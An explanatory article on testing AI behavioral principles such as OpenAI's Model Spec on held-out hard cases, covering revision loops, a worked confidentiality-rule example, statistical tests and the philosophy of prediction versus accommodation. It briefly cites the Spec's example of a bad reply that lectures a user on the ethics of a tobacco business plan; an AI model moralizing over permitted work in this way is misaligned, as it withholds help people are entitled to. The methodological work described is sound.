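# Held-out hard-case testing of AI behavioral principles

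## Revising principles on hard cases, and why some cases are kept back

Held-out hard-case testing checks whether the written principles meant to govern an AI system's behavior also work in situations that their writers did not consult when drafting or revising them. AI companies publish such principles under names like "constitution" or "model specification" and revise them frequently, often because someone has found a situation where the text leads to a bad answer. The new text will nearly always handle that situation, since it was written to do so, but checking whether it will handle the next one takes cases that had no part in the revision. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have long tested models in the same way, fitting them to one part of the data and scoring them on another part that they kept back.

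A *principle set* is a written list of rules or values meant to govern an AI system's behavior. A prominent example is the Model Spec, in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists its parts, including hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, defaults that they can override, and short worked examples that usually pair a prompt with a good reply and a bad one. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. In the good reply, the model provides the plan, while in the bad one it first asks the user to consider the ethics of the venture. This is a *hard case*, a described situation in which the principles conflict, offer no guidance, or seem to give the wrong answer. The *verdict* on a case is the answer that human judges have settled on, and it is the standard for scoring the principles.

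### The revision loop

Revision on hard cases goes round in a loop:

1. Authors draft the principles.
2. They collect hard cases from user complaints, incidents, testers, or a language model that writes them to order.
3. Human judges settle a verdict for each case.
4. Someone applies the principles to each case and notes every mismatch between the resulting answer and the verdict.
5. The authors reword the principles to remove the mismatches, then return to step 2.

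Step 2 now takes little effort. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 queries that each force a choice between two values. One query is about whether an internet company serving both wealthy cities and poor rural areas should charge the poorer customers less. They gave the queries to twelve models from four companies and scored each reply from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it). In more than 70,000 cases, replies from some models favored a value that replies from others opposed.

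Step 3 takes the most work. Zhang and colleagues had no verdicts for these queries, and they write that the pricing question has no objectively correct answer. A large set of such cases can show where the principles are vague, but nobody can grade the principles on them until people have settled the answers.

OpenAI's process resembles this loop, with some extra inputs. The company names four main drivers of updates: public feedback, problems that staff notice in development and testing, changes in its safety and behavior policies, and new capabilities or products. Only the first two supply hard cases; the others would lead to changes even if the text had handled every known case perfectly. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, and dozens of people have written parts of the document. This broad participation probably improves the text but makes it hard to keep a case hidden from everyone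 who edits it.

### OpenAI's revision of October 2026

OpenAI published a large revision of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, about ten weeks after a smaller one. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the smaller revision clarified how models should interact with teenagers and handle false premises, and removed outdated guidance for older models. The October version arranges the guidance under five values: a model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and act with care. It drops most of the detailed rules on style and adds a section on how a model should use memories and earlier conversations. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the revision by saying that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. Because this aim concerns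 unseen cases, a good score on familiar ones cannot show that the revision achieved it. OpenAI also asked the public where they disagree with the balance it had struck, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, and it can use the replies in the next round of revision.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts. He judged them similar in philosophy and practice, and most of the line edits improvements. His main new criticism is that many of the examples have "overdetermined answers" and so fail to teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. An answer is overdetermined when several independent reasons all lead to it. Any half-sensible version of the rules gets such a case right, so the case cannot help anyone tell a good version from a poor one.

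In one of the new examples, a user has told the model in an earlier conversation that she is pregnant, and a message it later drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this. Loupia's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) adds that the message is about changing restaurants. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) connects the example to a principle the Spec calls "contextual integrity", under which information that suits a private reply may be out of place in an email or a shared document.

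The example seems fairly easy because privacy, tact and relevance all favor silence, since the colleagues need only the name of the new restaurant. It would be harder if a colleague had asked why the sushi place would not do, because candor would then conflict with discretion. OpenAI said in March that it aimed to place examples "near an important decision boundary" and to keep them free of extraneous ambiguity so that the central conflict is clear. Those aims are compatible, but an author who tries too hard to remove ambiguity will tend to move the example away from the boundary. An easy example may still be useful as an illustration, but it has almost no value as a test case.

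### A confidentiality rule and two patches

To see what can go wrong in step 5, suppose an assistant starts with this rule: *Keep secret whatever the user has asked you to keep secret. Use anything else you know about the user wherever it is relevant.* Three hard cases then come in.

In the first case, a pregnant user asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurant. She never asked for secrecy, and the pregnancy is relevant to the change, so under the rule the assistant mentions it. In the second, a user who has mentioned a weekly therapy session wants to offer a client some times for a call, and the assistant tells the client that Thursday won't work because of therapy. In the third, the rule instead leads the assistant to withhold information it should share. A user once mentioned a penicillin allergy and asked the assistant to tell nobody, so the assistant leaves the allergy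 off when it helps the user with a hospital admission form.

Two authors each propose a repair. The *list patch* keeps the old rule and adds three exceptions: never mention a pregnancy to colleagues, never mention therapy when arranging a meeting, always put allergies on hospital forms. The *audience patch* replaces the rule altogether: *When you write to someone other than the user, include a fact about the user if, and only if, the user would expect that recipient to have it for that purpose.*

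Both patches get all three cases right. The next test uses two held-out cases. In the first, a user who has discussed his debts with the assistant wants to tell his football club that he will miss the away trip. In the second, a user who has a heart condition and has asked the assistant to tell nobody wants help with a diving school's medical questionnaire.

| Case | Verdict | Original rule | List patch | Audience patch |
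|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pregnancy, message to colleagues | Leave out | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 2. Therapy, times for a client | Leave out | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3. Allergy, hospital form | Include | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 4. Debts, message to the club (unseen) | Leave out | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 5. Heart condition, diving form (unseen) | Include | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The list patch fails on cases 4 and 5 because none of its exceptions mentions debts or diving schools, so the assistant falls back on the old rule. The audience patch states the reason that the first three verdicts had in common, and that reason also applies to cases 4 and 5.

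The choice of unseen cases matters a good deal. The list patch would have passed if the unseen case had been a pregnant user who wants to tell colleagues that she will skip the team hike. That case belongs to the same *case family* as the first one, a group of variants on one underlying scenario. A test of such near copies would make the list patch look as good as its rival.

### Three kinds of case set

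The list patch is a mild form of a revision that anyone can make mechanically. Given any principle set P and n cases with their verdicts, a reviser can write a new set P′ that adds n exceptions to P, each prescribing the correct verdict for one of the cases, and otherwise agrees with P. P′ scores 100% on the n cases, however bad P was, but does no better than P on any other case. If P was right on 60% of new cases, P′ is right on 60% of them too.

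The *generalization gap* measures this as the score on the cases used for revision minus the score on cases never used for revision. It is 40 percentage points for P′, 100 for the list patch and zero for the audience patch, though two unseen cases would be far too few for a real estimate.

Narrow exceptions are sometimes correct. Hospital forms may well deserve their own rule, and a set of principles with no specific clauses would leave a lot to the reader's judgment. But a set of principles can score perfectly on the cases that prompted its exceptions whether those exceptions were wise or merely convenient.

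Testers therefore need to keep track of how each case has been used:

- The *revision set* holds the cases that rule authors look at while they change the principles. Cases 1 to 3 are the revision set in the example.
- The *selection set* holds cases used only to choose between candidate versions. Machine-learning researchers often call it a validation set.
- The *reserved set* holds cases with verdicts that have influenced neither the wording nor the choice of version. These are the held-out cases.

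People tend to overlook the middle category, the selection set. When the team revising the confidentiality rule first opens cases 4 and 5, they are a reserved set. If the team then adopts the audience patch because it did better on them, the cases become a selection set, even though nobody changed either patch in response. The winning patch's score is now slightly suspect. Even among twenty equally good candidates, one will do best on any given handful of cases, so part of the winner's lead will be luck. An unbiased estimate for the adopted version requires further cases that were not used to make the choice.

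### Text, judge and trained model

"Does the rule handle this case?" can mean at least three things, depending on whether the tester scores the text as a human reads it, the text as a *judge model* applies it, or the behavior of a model trained on the text. A judge model is a language model that applies the principles to a case or scores another model's answer.

OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for human readers. Its standard for a substantive rule is that one reader can answer a realistic prompt and another can clearly tell whether the answer complies, with some allowance for judgment in borderline cases. Judge models do not reliably meet that standard. When Zhang and colleagues had three of them decide whether replies complied with the Model Spec, their agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In one instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro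 passed a reply that pushed back on the user's request because a conscientious employee would do so. Claude Sonnet 4 failed the same reply because the user had only asked for a transformation of supplied material, which the Spec permits. Both readings have some basis in the text, so the disagreement may be partly due to the Spec itself.

A trained model may depart from its principles even when the text is sound. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Spec. A judge model received the Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance meant for that prompt, and scored each reply from 1 to 7. Guo and Wolfe took the median of five scores and counted 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. Both were judged against the same text, so its wording cannot explain the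 17-point difference, although OpenAI had changed some of the policies after training GPT-4o. According to OpenAI, training may lag behind the latest revision or accidentally teach the wrong thing, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may learn the right outputs for reasons that lead it wrong in other situations.

Even a clear mismatch in such a test has to be investigated to find its cause. To check their scoring notes, Guo and Wolfe had humans label sample replies, compared the labels with the judge model's results, and reviewed each disagreement by hand. The error could be in the note, in the judge model's interpretation of it, or in the human label.

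In the debt case, a human reader, a judge model and a trained model can each apply the same patch differently. A human who reads the audience patch sees at once that the football club should not be told about the debts. A judge model might pass a reply that mentions them, on the grounds that friends expect candor. A model trained on the patch might mention them anyway because other parts of its training rewarded full explanations. Equally, a model trained on the defective list patch could leave the debts out because it learned general discretion elsewhere. Rewording the rule is the right remedy only when the text is at fault, and a score on the trained model's behavior is not enough to show that.

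### Reserving, redrawing and separating roles

Whichever of these a developer tests, the held-out cases have to be protected from *contamination*, any route by which information about them reaches the rule authors, the principles or the model tested. Developers can settle the verdicts on a set of cases in advance and keep both cases and verdicts from the rule authors until a version is finished, though the set becomes less useful with repeated use. They can also write or sample *fresh cases* after each revision, so that the authors could not have fitted the text to them. Finally, they can have the cases written and judged, perhaps for a shared case repository, by people who do not write the rules.

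## Theory: what one test on reserved cases can show

Reserving cases is the easiest of the three methods to analyze, because a single test on a sealed set is an ordinary statistical sample. If the reserved cases had no influence on the text, its score on them is an unbiased estimate of how often it would be right on other cases of the same sort, at least until someone revises the text in response to the results. The estimate's reliability depends on the number of cases, how similar they are to one another, and how trustworthy the verdicts are.

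### The protocol

1. Judges settle the verdict on every case before anyone starts revising.
2. The tester groups the cases into families and assigns whole families to the revision set, the selection set or the reserved set.
3. Someone other than the rule authors keeps the reserved cases and their verdicts sealed until a version is final.
4. The team writes down the pass mark and how it will calculate the result.
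5. The tester scores the old and new principles on the same cases, with the same human or model applying both.
6. The team reports the result once, whatever it is.

The verdicts come first because judges who have already read the new text may lean toward whatever it prescribes. As for the split, suppose every family has five cases and the tester flips a coin for each case. The chance that a reserved case's four siblings are all reserved too is only 1 in 16. Nearly every reserved case would therefore have a close relative among the cases the authors studied, and the list patch from the confidentiality example would look much better than it is.

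A pass mark should account for uncertainty as well as the score. "At least 80% right" could mean 80 matches out of 100, or it could mean good evidence that the true rate exceeds 80%, which requires 88 matches by the calculation method below.

### A score of 82 out of 100

Suppose the reserved set holds 100 confidentiality cases, each with a yes-or-no verdict on whether the assistant should pass on some fact about the user. The audience patch matches 82 of the verdicts. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with this result:

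(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed score of 0.82, n is 100, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 73% to 88%. If testers drew many such sets and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The more familiar textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 74% to 90% here. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small test sets with known success rates and found that such intervals contained the true rate too seldom. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. With smaller sets the method can fail completely. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, which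 leaves no room for failure, whereas the Wilson interval starts at 84%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson method or a simple Bayesian one, both of which worked well in their simulations even for small samples.

All of these intervals account only for random sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explicitly assumes that the questions are a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. For hard cases, that population consists of whatever cases the collection method tends to produce. If a reserved set is built from user complaints, the team can estimate how the assistant handles situations that users complain about, but will learn little about situations where it gave away a secret and nobody noticed, however narrow the interval.

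### Comparing the old text with the new

The old rule matched 76 of the same 100 verdicts, so the audience patch leads by six points. Both versions were right on 71 cases and both were wrong on 13. Of the 16 cases where they differed, the patch was right on 11 and the old rule on 5.

The *exact McNemar test* uses only those 16 disagreements. If neither version were better, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. Sixteen fair tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 about 21% of the time, so p ≈ 0.21. By the usual standard of 0.05, the team has not shown an improvement, which would have required a split of at least 13 to 3.

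Testing both versions on the same cases is still much better than giving each its own set. The standard error of the six-point difference is about 4 points with shared cases and would be 5.7 with separate ones. This is because a case that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other, and the shared difficulty cancels out when the scores are subtracted. Miller calls the gain "free" and advises researchers to take it wherever they can.

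Even so, 100 cases are too few to reliably detect a modest lead of one version over another. Miller's sample-size formula gives the number of cases needed as (1.96 + 0.84)² times the variance of the case-by-case differences, divided by the square of the true lead. If the versions disagree on 16% of cases, a team needs about 340 independent cases for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of six points. With 100 cases, the lead must be about 11 points for the same chance. Few developers will have hundreds of hard cases with carefully settled verdicts, so a single test is mostly useful for detecting large improvements and large failures.

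Authors often want to show only that a revision made for some other reason did no harm. A p-value of 0.21 doesn't show this either, since a small test may have missed the harm. They need to fix a tolerance in advance, say a loss of no more than five points, and check whether the whole interval for the difference lies above −5. A rough 95% interval here runs from −2 to +14 points, so the audience patch would pass. For sets this small, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of that interval that accounts for the pairing.

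*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines equivalence tests of this kind with a *null test*, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. Testers of principles could do the same by having a judge model apply the old text twice. If its answers change on six cases between the two runs, a six-point lead is weak evidence that the new text is better.

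### Twenty families of five

The calculations so far treat the 100 cases as independent. Splitting by family keeps near copies from straddling the line between revision set and reserved set, but it doesn't stop them from piling up on the reserved side. Suppose the 100 cases are really 20 families with five variants each, and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent cases that would carry the same information:

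n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 33

Here m is the number of cases in a family and ρ is the correlation within it. The set would count as 20 independent cases, one per family, if the correlation were 1, and as the full 100 if it were zero. With 33 effective cases, the interval around the score of 82% widens to roughly 66% to 91%.

Clustering has effects this large in real test sets. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error. The same correction applies to score differences when comparing two versions. A revision that does better on all five variants of the pregnancy case may therefore provide only one independent piece of evidence.

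Miller's paper recommends a standard error adjusted for clusters, which requires many clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that this adjustment also produces intervals that are too narrow in small samples. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters explicitly had the right coverage at every sample size. Their advice seems better suited to a reserved set with 20 families. The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers established statistical methods for paired and clustered comparisons, so testers need not program everything from scratch.

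The simplest solution is to collect more varied cases. A sixth variant in every family would add 20 cases but raise the effective size only from 33 to 34, while 20 unrelated cases would raise it to about 53. Variants still help show whether a rule depends on irrelevant wording, but a tester should treat each family as one unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* treats paraphrases this way, resampling whole questions to calculate its uncertainty.

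### When some verdicts are wrong

More cases will not help if the verdicts are unreliable. Let a be the share of cases on which the principles give the right answer, and e the share of yes-or-no verdicts that are wrong at random. The principles match a verdict when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected score is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a tenth of the verdicts used for scoring are wrong, principles that are right 95% of the time will score 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, and perfect principles will score 90%. A developer who sees scores stay in the high eighties may therefore keep rewriting principles that need little fixing.

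Random errors also shrink the difference between versions, by a factor of 1 − 2e. A true lead of 10 points becomes 8, which is harder to detect, but on average the better version stays ahead. Errors that follow a pattern can reverse the ranking, because one version may reproduce them more often than the other. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten test sets were wrong. In one comparison, the image classifier NASNet did better than ResNet-18 on the original labels but worse on the corrected ones. Similarly, if the judges of confidentiality cases tended to treat all medical facts as secret, a rule with the same bias could beat a more sensible one.

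To estimate e, a team can give the same cases to two panels that work separately. If each panel is wrong on a tenth of the cases, independently of the other, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. The same calculation in reverse turns 82% agreement into an estimated error rate of 10% per panel. But raw agreement can be misleadingly high when one answer is much more common. *Cohen's kappa*, the two-rater relative of Fleiss's kappa, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the largest value that difference could take. If both panels say "leave out" half the time, chance alone gives 50% agreement and the kappa is 0.64. If both say it 80% of the time, chance gives 68% and the kappa drops to 0.44, although the panels still agree on 82% of cases.

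Neither figure will reveal a mistake that both panels make. Two panels recruited from the same company, with the same training, may almost always agree and have all the same blind spots.

Dropping the cases on which the panels disagree can make the labels more accurate, but it also shrinks the test set. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil phone call has finished, records two "witnesses" for each label. An estimated 99.3% of the labels were right where the witnesses agreed, and 93.5% where they disagreed. Dropping the disputed clips would remove 38% of the test set.

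The loss is probably more serious for hard cases, since people tend to disagree exactly where principles conflict. Suppose the panels agree on 70 cases out of 100, and the principles are right on 95% of these but only 55% of the other 30. The true rate is 83%, but a team that dropped the disputed cases would report 95%, a figure that covers only the hard cases people find easy to judge. It is better to have a third panel settle the disputed cases and to report the two groups separately. If the third panel finds that reasonable people can accept either answer, the verdict can be "either", and the case then tests only whether the principles rule out something worse.

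### Prediction and accommodation

Anyone who holds back cases assumes that success on them is better evidence than success on the cases the authors studied. Philosophers of science have argued about the general form of this assumption for nearly two centuries. A theory *accommodates* a fact if its author designed it to fit that fact, and *predicts* the fact if it fits without being designed to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell thought that successful predictions carry special weight because a theory was unlikely to get a surprising result right by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions serve to impress "the ignorant vulgar".

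Patrick Maher's thought experiment makes Whewell's side look attractive. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another announces all 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Only the second person's prediction about the last toss seems worth betting on, because that person apparently has a method that works. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. The first person's prediction then seems about as good as the second's, because anyone can see the pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lange concluded that accommodation is suspect to the extent that it tends to yield an "arbitrary conjunction", a set of claims where support for one lends no support to the others. The list patch is such a set, since being right about pregnancies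 gives no reason to trust it on allergies, let alone debts.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference between prediction and accommodation to *overfitting*, or fitting a theory so closely to past data that it captures accidental features of the data. They suggest that accommodation is flawed only when the method used doesn't guard against overfitting. In their example, Penny Predictor forms a theory from part of the data and then correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before forming hers. If nobody knows what the theories are or how the two arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, but Annie's good fit is not evidence that she avoided overfitting.

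But sometimes an evaluator can check for overfitting directly. For statistical models, they can use the Akaike criterion, which takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. The result estimates how well the model will predict new data. Hitchcock and Sober think that who predicted what no longer matters once two models have such scores, or if Penny and Annie propose the same theory.

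Reserving cases does not make a principle better, but it gives evidence of the principle's quality to people who can't assess it in some other way. If one team writes the audience patch after reading all five cases and another writes the same words after reading three, the two patches are equally good. For principles there is no good substitute for this evidence, because nobody knows how to count the adjustable parameters in a paragraph of English, and a short rule with a vague word like "appropriate" may be more flexible than a page of exceptions.

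The main objection to giving prediction special credit is that timing itself cannot matter. John Maynard Keynes called the peculiar virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have independent grounds for it, and that those grounds, rather than the timing, justify the extra credit. Most later defenders of prediction have agreed that dates don't matter. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, notes that people often still count the shift as a prediction of general relativity, because Einstein seemingly did not use it in building the theory. On this view, credit depends on whether the theorist used the data, regardless of when anyone obtained them.

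The reserved-set protocol depends on this reply. Its verdicts predate the revised principles, so they would not count as predictions if timing were the test. They count because the rule authors did not use them. Timing still matters in practice. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, note that it is fairly easy to establish whether a prediction came before the evidence and harder to establish whether a scientist used known evidence. A rule author who glanced at a case last spring may honestly believe that it had no effect. Sealing the cases lets reviewers check who had access to the file instead of relying on the author's memory.

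Old verdicts have an advantage because judges who fixed them before the new principles existed could not have adjusted them to fit those principles. Dellsén makes the same argument about data, which deserve more trust when a theorist designs a hypothesis to fit them, since nobody can have doctored them to fit the hypothesis. Sealing the verdicts adds a protection that rarely accompanies the first, because it also prevents the people writing the principles from fitting the text to the verdicts.

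Success on the revision set still provides some evidence. In Deborah Mayo's counterexample, someone averages a class's SAT scores and then states the average. The claim comes straight from the data, which support it as strongly as possible. The three original confidentiality cases likewise provide some support for the audience patch, since a single short reason covers them all.

### Williamson on overfitting in philosophy

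Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, extends the argument to philosophy, where people test general statements against verdicts on imagined cases, much as rule authors do. In this draft chapter for a book published in 2024, he discusses attempts to define terms such as "know". One old definition of knowledge is justified true belief. But someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock seems to have a justified true belief without knowing the time, so philosophers added a condition. Others found a counterexample to the new definition, and the definitions kept getting longer for decades. Williamson compares them to the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to planetary orbits whenever an observation did not fit.

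For any n points on a graph with different horizontal positions, there is a polynomial of degree n − 1 or less that passes through all of them, including the mistaken measurements, and it may swing wildly between points. An author who can fit every point this way gets no warning that one is wrong, because none stands out. A simpler curve misses a few points, and some of those will be the bad ones.

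Besides failing on new cases, the list patch adds the judges' errors to the rules, because the reviser writes an exception for every mismatch, even when the verdict is wrong. At an error rate of 3.3%, the average from the ten machine-learning test sets, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 100 verdicts is wrong.

A more complex theory is sometimes better, as Williamson acknowledges. Around 1960, Saul Kripke transformed the logic of possibility and necessity by adding a parameter for possible worlds, and the extra complexity was well worth it. Similarly, a new clause in a set of principles may be a discovery, or it may only be a patch to fit the cases already known. Testing the principles on unseen cases is one of the few ways to tell which.

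### Reopening a verdict

If verdicts can be wrong, a failed case may reflect a mistaken verdict rather than a flawed principle. In the earlier example, principles that are right 95% of the time score 86%. They fail 14 cases in 100 on average, and in 9.5 of those the principles are right and the verdict is wrong. This objection gets stronger as the principles improve, because the judges' mistakes then account for a larger share of the failures. Williamson borrows the term *error-fragile* for a method in which a single wrong observation can permanently rule out a correct theory. A protocol that never reconsidered a verdict would have that flaw.

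Reconsidering them freely would be no better. The audience patch gained 11 cases and lost 5. If its authors persuade the judges to turn two of the losses into gains, the split becomes 13 to 3 and the p-value falls from 0.21 to 0.02. Some people will also appeal more readily than others. *Timothy Williamson, Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (Greco, 2025) describes Williamson as a "paradigmatic bullet biter", a thinker who accepts a theory's odd consequences, such as a single hair that marks the boundary between bald and not bald. A rule author with that temperament could sincerely explain away many failed cases.

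The chapter sets a demanding standard for blaming faulty intuitions. Someone who wants to save the old definition of knowledge this way would have to name the mental shortcut responsible, give independent evidence that people use it, and show how it leads to the verdict in question. Williamson adds a fourth demand, an explanation of why the word "know" nevertheless refers to justified true belief. The first three also apply to testing AI principles. An author who thinks the judges overreacted to the word "therapy" should be able to show that they also overreact to it in cases that don't bear on the principles.

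In a well-known precedent from physics, two expeditions measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight during the solar eclipse of 1919. Each produced a result in favor of Einstein, but the one to Sobral, Brazil, also produced a result against him. The physicists discarded that result because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo considers this legitimate because there was evidence that the images were unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Robert Hudson has questioned how good that evidence was.

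A protocol can include the same requirement. Before anyone opens the reserved set, the team lists acceptable grounds for an appeal: the case description contains an error or omits a decisive fact, the judges misread it, or they decided a relevantly identical case the other way. It is not enough that the principle's answer seems more sensible, although that may be a good reason to think harder about the next version. The appeal then goes to judges who see neither the principles nor the scores. They receive the challenged cases mixed with a similar number that the new text passed, because rechecking only the failures could raise the score but never lower it.

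If a verdict changes, the tester rescores both versions. In *TamilEOT*, one listener judged 197 clips to check the dataset's labels, and on three of them all seven labelers had given the opposite answer. The builders listened again and found that the labelers were right. They keep such corrections in a single file and recalculate every later figure from it, so that each correction applies to all of them. A team testing principles should publish the original score next to the corrected one, with the reason for each change. The challenged cases then move to the revision set, since the authors have now read them closely and argued about them.

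## Theory: how repeated use spoils a reserved set

A team that has paid judges to settle several hundred verdicts will want to test on those cases more than once. But with each further test, the team can learn a little about the cases and use it when revising the principles, and the scores then start to make the principles look better than they are. How fast this happens depends more on what the team learns from each test than on the number of tests.

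### The best of twenty versions

The mildest kind of reuse is to score several finished versions on the same cases and adopt the winner. Suppose a team has 20 versions of the confidentiality rule, each of which is really right 80% of the time, and scores them all on 100 reserved cases. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, so by luck alone some versions will score in the high eighties and others in the low seventies. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore score about 87.5%, which makes it look 7.5 points better than it is. (An exact binomial calculation gives 7.2 points.)

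This *selection bias* will usually be smaller in practice, because versions written by the same team share most of their wording and so most of their mistakes. If the scores of any two versions have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation falls by half, to 3.7 points. Adding more candidates increases the bias only slowly. The best of 100 independent versions would look 10 points too good, only 2.5 more than the best of 20. Arora and Zhang (2021) give the general rule in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*. If nobody consults the test set while designing t versions, the largest error among their scores grows only in proportion to √(log t / N), where N is the number of cases.

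### Ten useless clauses

*Adaptive reuse*, in which the authors let the test result for one version influence the next, does more damage. Suppose the current text gets 60 clear cases right and does no better than chance on 40 borderline ones, so it scores about 80%. The authors have ten optional clauses, each of which reverses the answer on a different four of the borderline cases. Each reversal is as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one, so none of the clauses is a real improvement. The authors try them one at a time and keep every clause that raises the score.

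A clause fixes all four of its cases with probability 1/16, which adds four points. With probability 4/16 it fixes three and spoils one, which adds two. Trying a clause and keeping it only if it helps therefore gains 4 × 1/16 + 2 × 4/16 = 0.75 points on average. With every kept clause included, the final text scores 87.5% on average on the reserved set but is still right on only 80% of new cases, even though nobody has read a reserved case or done anything obviously wrong. The single best clause could have added at most four points, so much of the 7.5-point inflation comes from combining clauses that each looked slightly helpful.

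In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) describe a statistical version of this mistake. A scientist tests many weak hypotheses on pure noise, notes which way each result leans, and combines them into one strong hypothesis that passes easily. They think an honest but insufficiently careful scientist could make this error.

The usual correction for multiple tests does not help. The Bonferroni method divides the permitted probability of error by the number of tests, here 11, counting the ten clauses and the final text. It works because the probability of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities of error. But that sum has to cover a list that could have been written down before anyone saw results, and the final text could not have been listed in advance because the authors chose which clauses to keep based on the scores. Keeping or dropping each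 of ten clauses allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible texts, and choosing among them by their clauses' scores on the reserved cases led to a text that those cases overrate. A valid correction has to cover all 1,024. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that accounting for multiple tests is easy only if the set of hypotheses is known and independent of the reserved data.

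### How many cases ten rounds require

Counting the texts that authors could have written also shows how large a reserved set has to be. For one version fixed in advance, *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the probability that its score on n independent cases is more than ε away from its true success rate. That probability is at most 2e^(−2nε²). If the authors could arrive at any of M versions, the probability that at least one of the M scores is that far off is at most M times as large. Setting the total equal to a permitted failure probability δ and solving for n gives

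n = ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

Suppose a team plans ten rounds and accepts a 5% chance that at least one score is more than 5 points from the truth. Then ε and δ are both 0.05, and the answer depends on M.

| What the authors learn | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing until all ten versions are final | About 1,200 |
| Pass or fail each round, with a new set after the first pass | About 1,200 |
| Pass or fail each round | About 2,100 |
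| One of five grades each round | About 4,000 |
| The exact score each round | More than 20,000 |
| Anything, with a new set each round | About 12,000 in total |
| The text of the failed cases, with the same set each round | No guarantee at any realistic size |

If the authors finish all ten versions before anyone tests them, M is 10 and n is ln(400)/0.005, or about 1,200. If they hear "pass" or "fail" after each round, the next version can depend on the results so far. Ten pass-or-fail results allow at most 2¹⁰ different sequences, so M is at most 1,024 and n is ln(40,960)/0.005, or about 2,100. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument in a system that automatically tests each new version of a machine-learning model. Multiplying the number of possible versions by a hundred less than doubles the number of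 cases needed, because n grows with the logarithm of M.

Renggli and colleagues also show that giving a pass-or-fail answer does not raise the requirement if the team replaces the set as soon as a version passes. Every answer before then is "fail", so the versions can follow only one path, and the ten along it might as well have been fixed in advance. Nakkiran and Błasiok extend this to authors who stop after k passes in s tests, for whom M is at most sᵏ. Stopping after the second pass rather than the first raises the requirement to about 1,700.

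More detailed answers require more test cases. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development*, count the paths for a system that returns one of several grades. By their formula, five grades require about 4,000 cases. Treating every possible score as a separate grade requires more than 20,000, so collecting a new set of 1,200 for each of the ten rounds would take fewer cases. The people writing the principles could also read each new set in full once they have their result.

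If the authors read the failed cases and then test on them again, counting the possible revisions no longer gives a useful limit, because a page of case descriptions can lead to too many different ones. At the extreme, the authors could write another list patch, which would score 100% on the next test.

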